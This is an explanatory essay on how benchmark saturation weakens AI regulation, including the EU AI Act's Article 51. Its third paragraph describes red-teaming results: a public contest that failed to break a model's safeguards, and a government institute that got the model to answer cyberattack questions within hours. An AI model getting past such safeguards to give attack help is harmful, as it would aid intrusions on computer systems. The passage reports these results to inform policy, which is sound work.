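ExploitBench went from publication to a perfect score in about four months. A developer can replace a saturated test within weeks, but a legislature usually can't. Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially likely to go out of date. They consider a saturated test with known faults the worst case, because a high score on it makes a question about capability look settled when it isn't.

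A law might place special duties on every model that scores above 80% on a named test. If lawmakers were worried about the capability needed to score 80%, saturation isn't a problem, and the law correctly covers more models each year. But if they used that score as a sign of something much more dangerous, the law will soon treat a cheap model the same as the most powerful one.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls under stricter rules if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials assess with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act does not set a fixed list of tests, so officials can change them without changing the law. This leaves developers with less certainty and gives everyone more room to argue over which test should count.

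Lists can also include tests of good behaviour, where a score at the ceiling misleads in the opposite direction, by making a model look safer than it is. Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether a model keeps to its developer's rules when a user tries to override them. This is evidence only about attacks like those in the test. In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, and nobody found a method that worked on most or all of the forbidden tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about attacking computer systems within a few hours. After about two more days, its method sometimes worked for several steps of an attack, though not reliably for a whole one. The contest and the institute had different goals, so the results are compatible, but a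 regulator who had seen only the contest results would have expected the safeguards to hold for longer.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that developers report the best result along with the uncertainty of their scores and how closely the top models cluster. A law could require this for any test a developer uses, and could bar a test from counting as evidence of safety once its scores no longer distinguish the leading models. An independent party would still have to choose the replacement, because a developer could otherwise choose tests that make its model look harmless.
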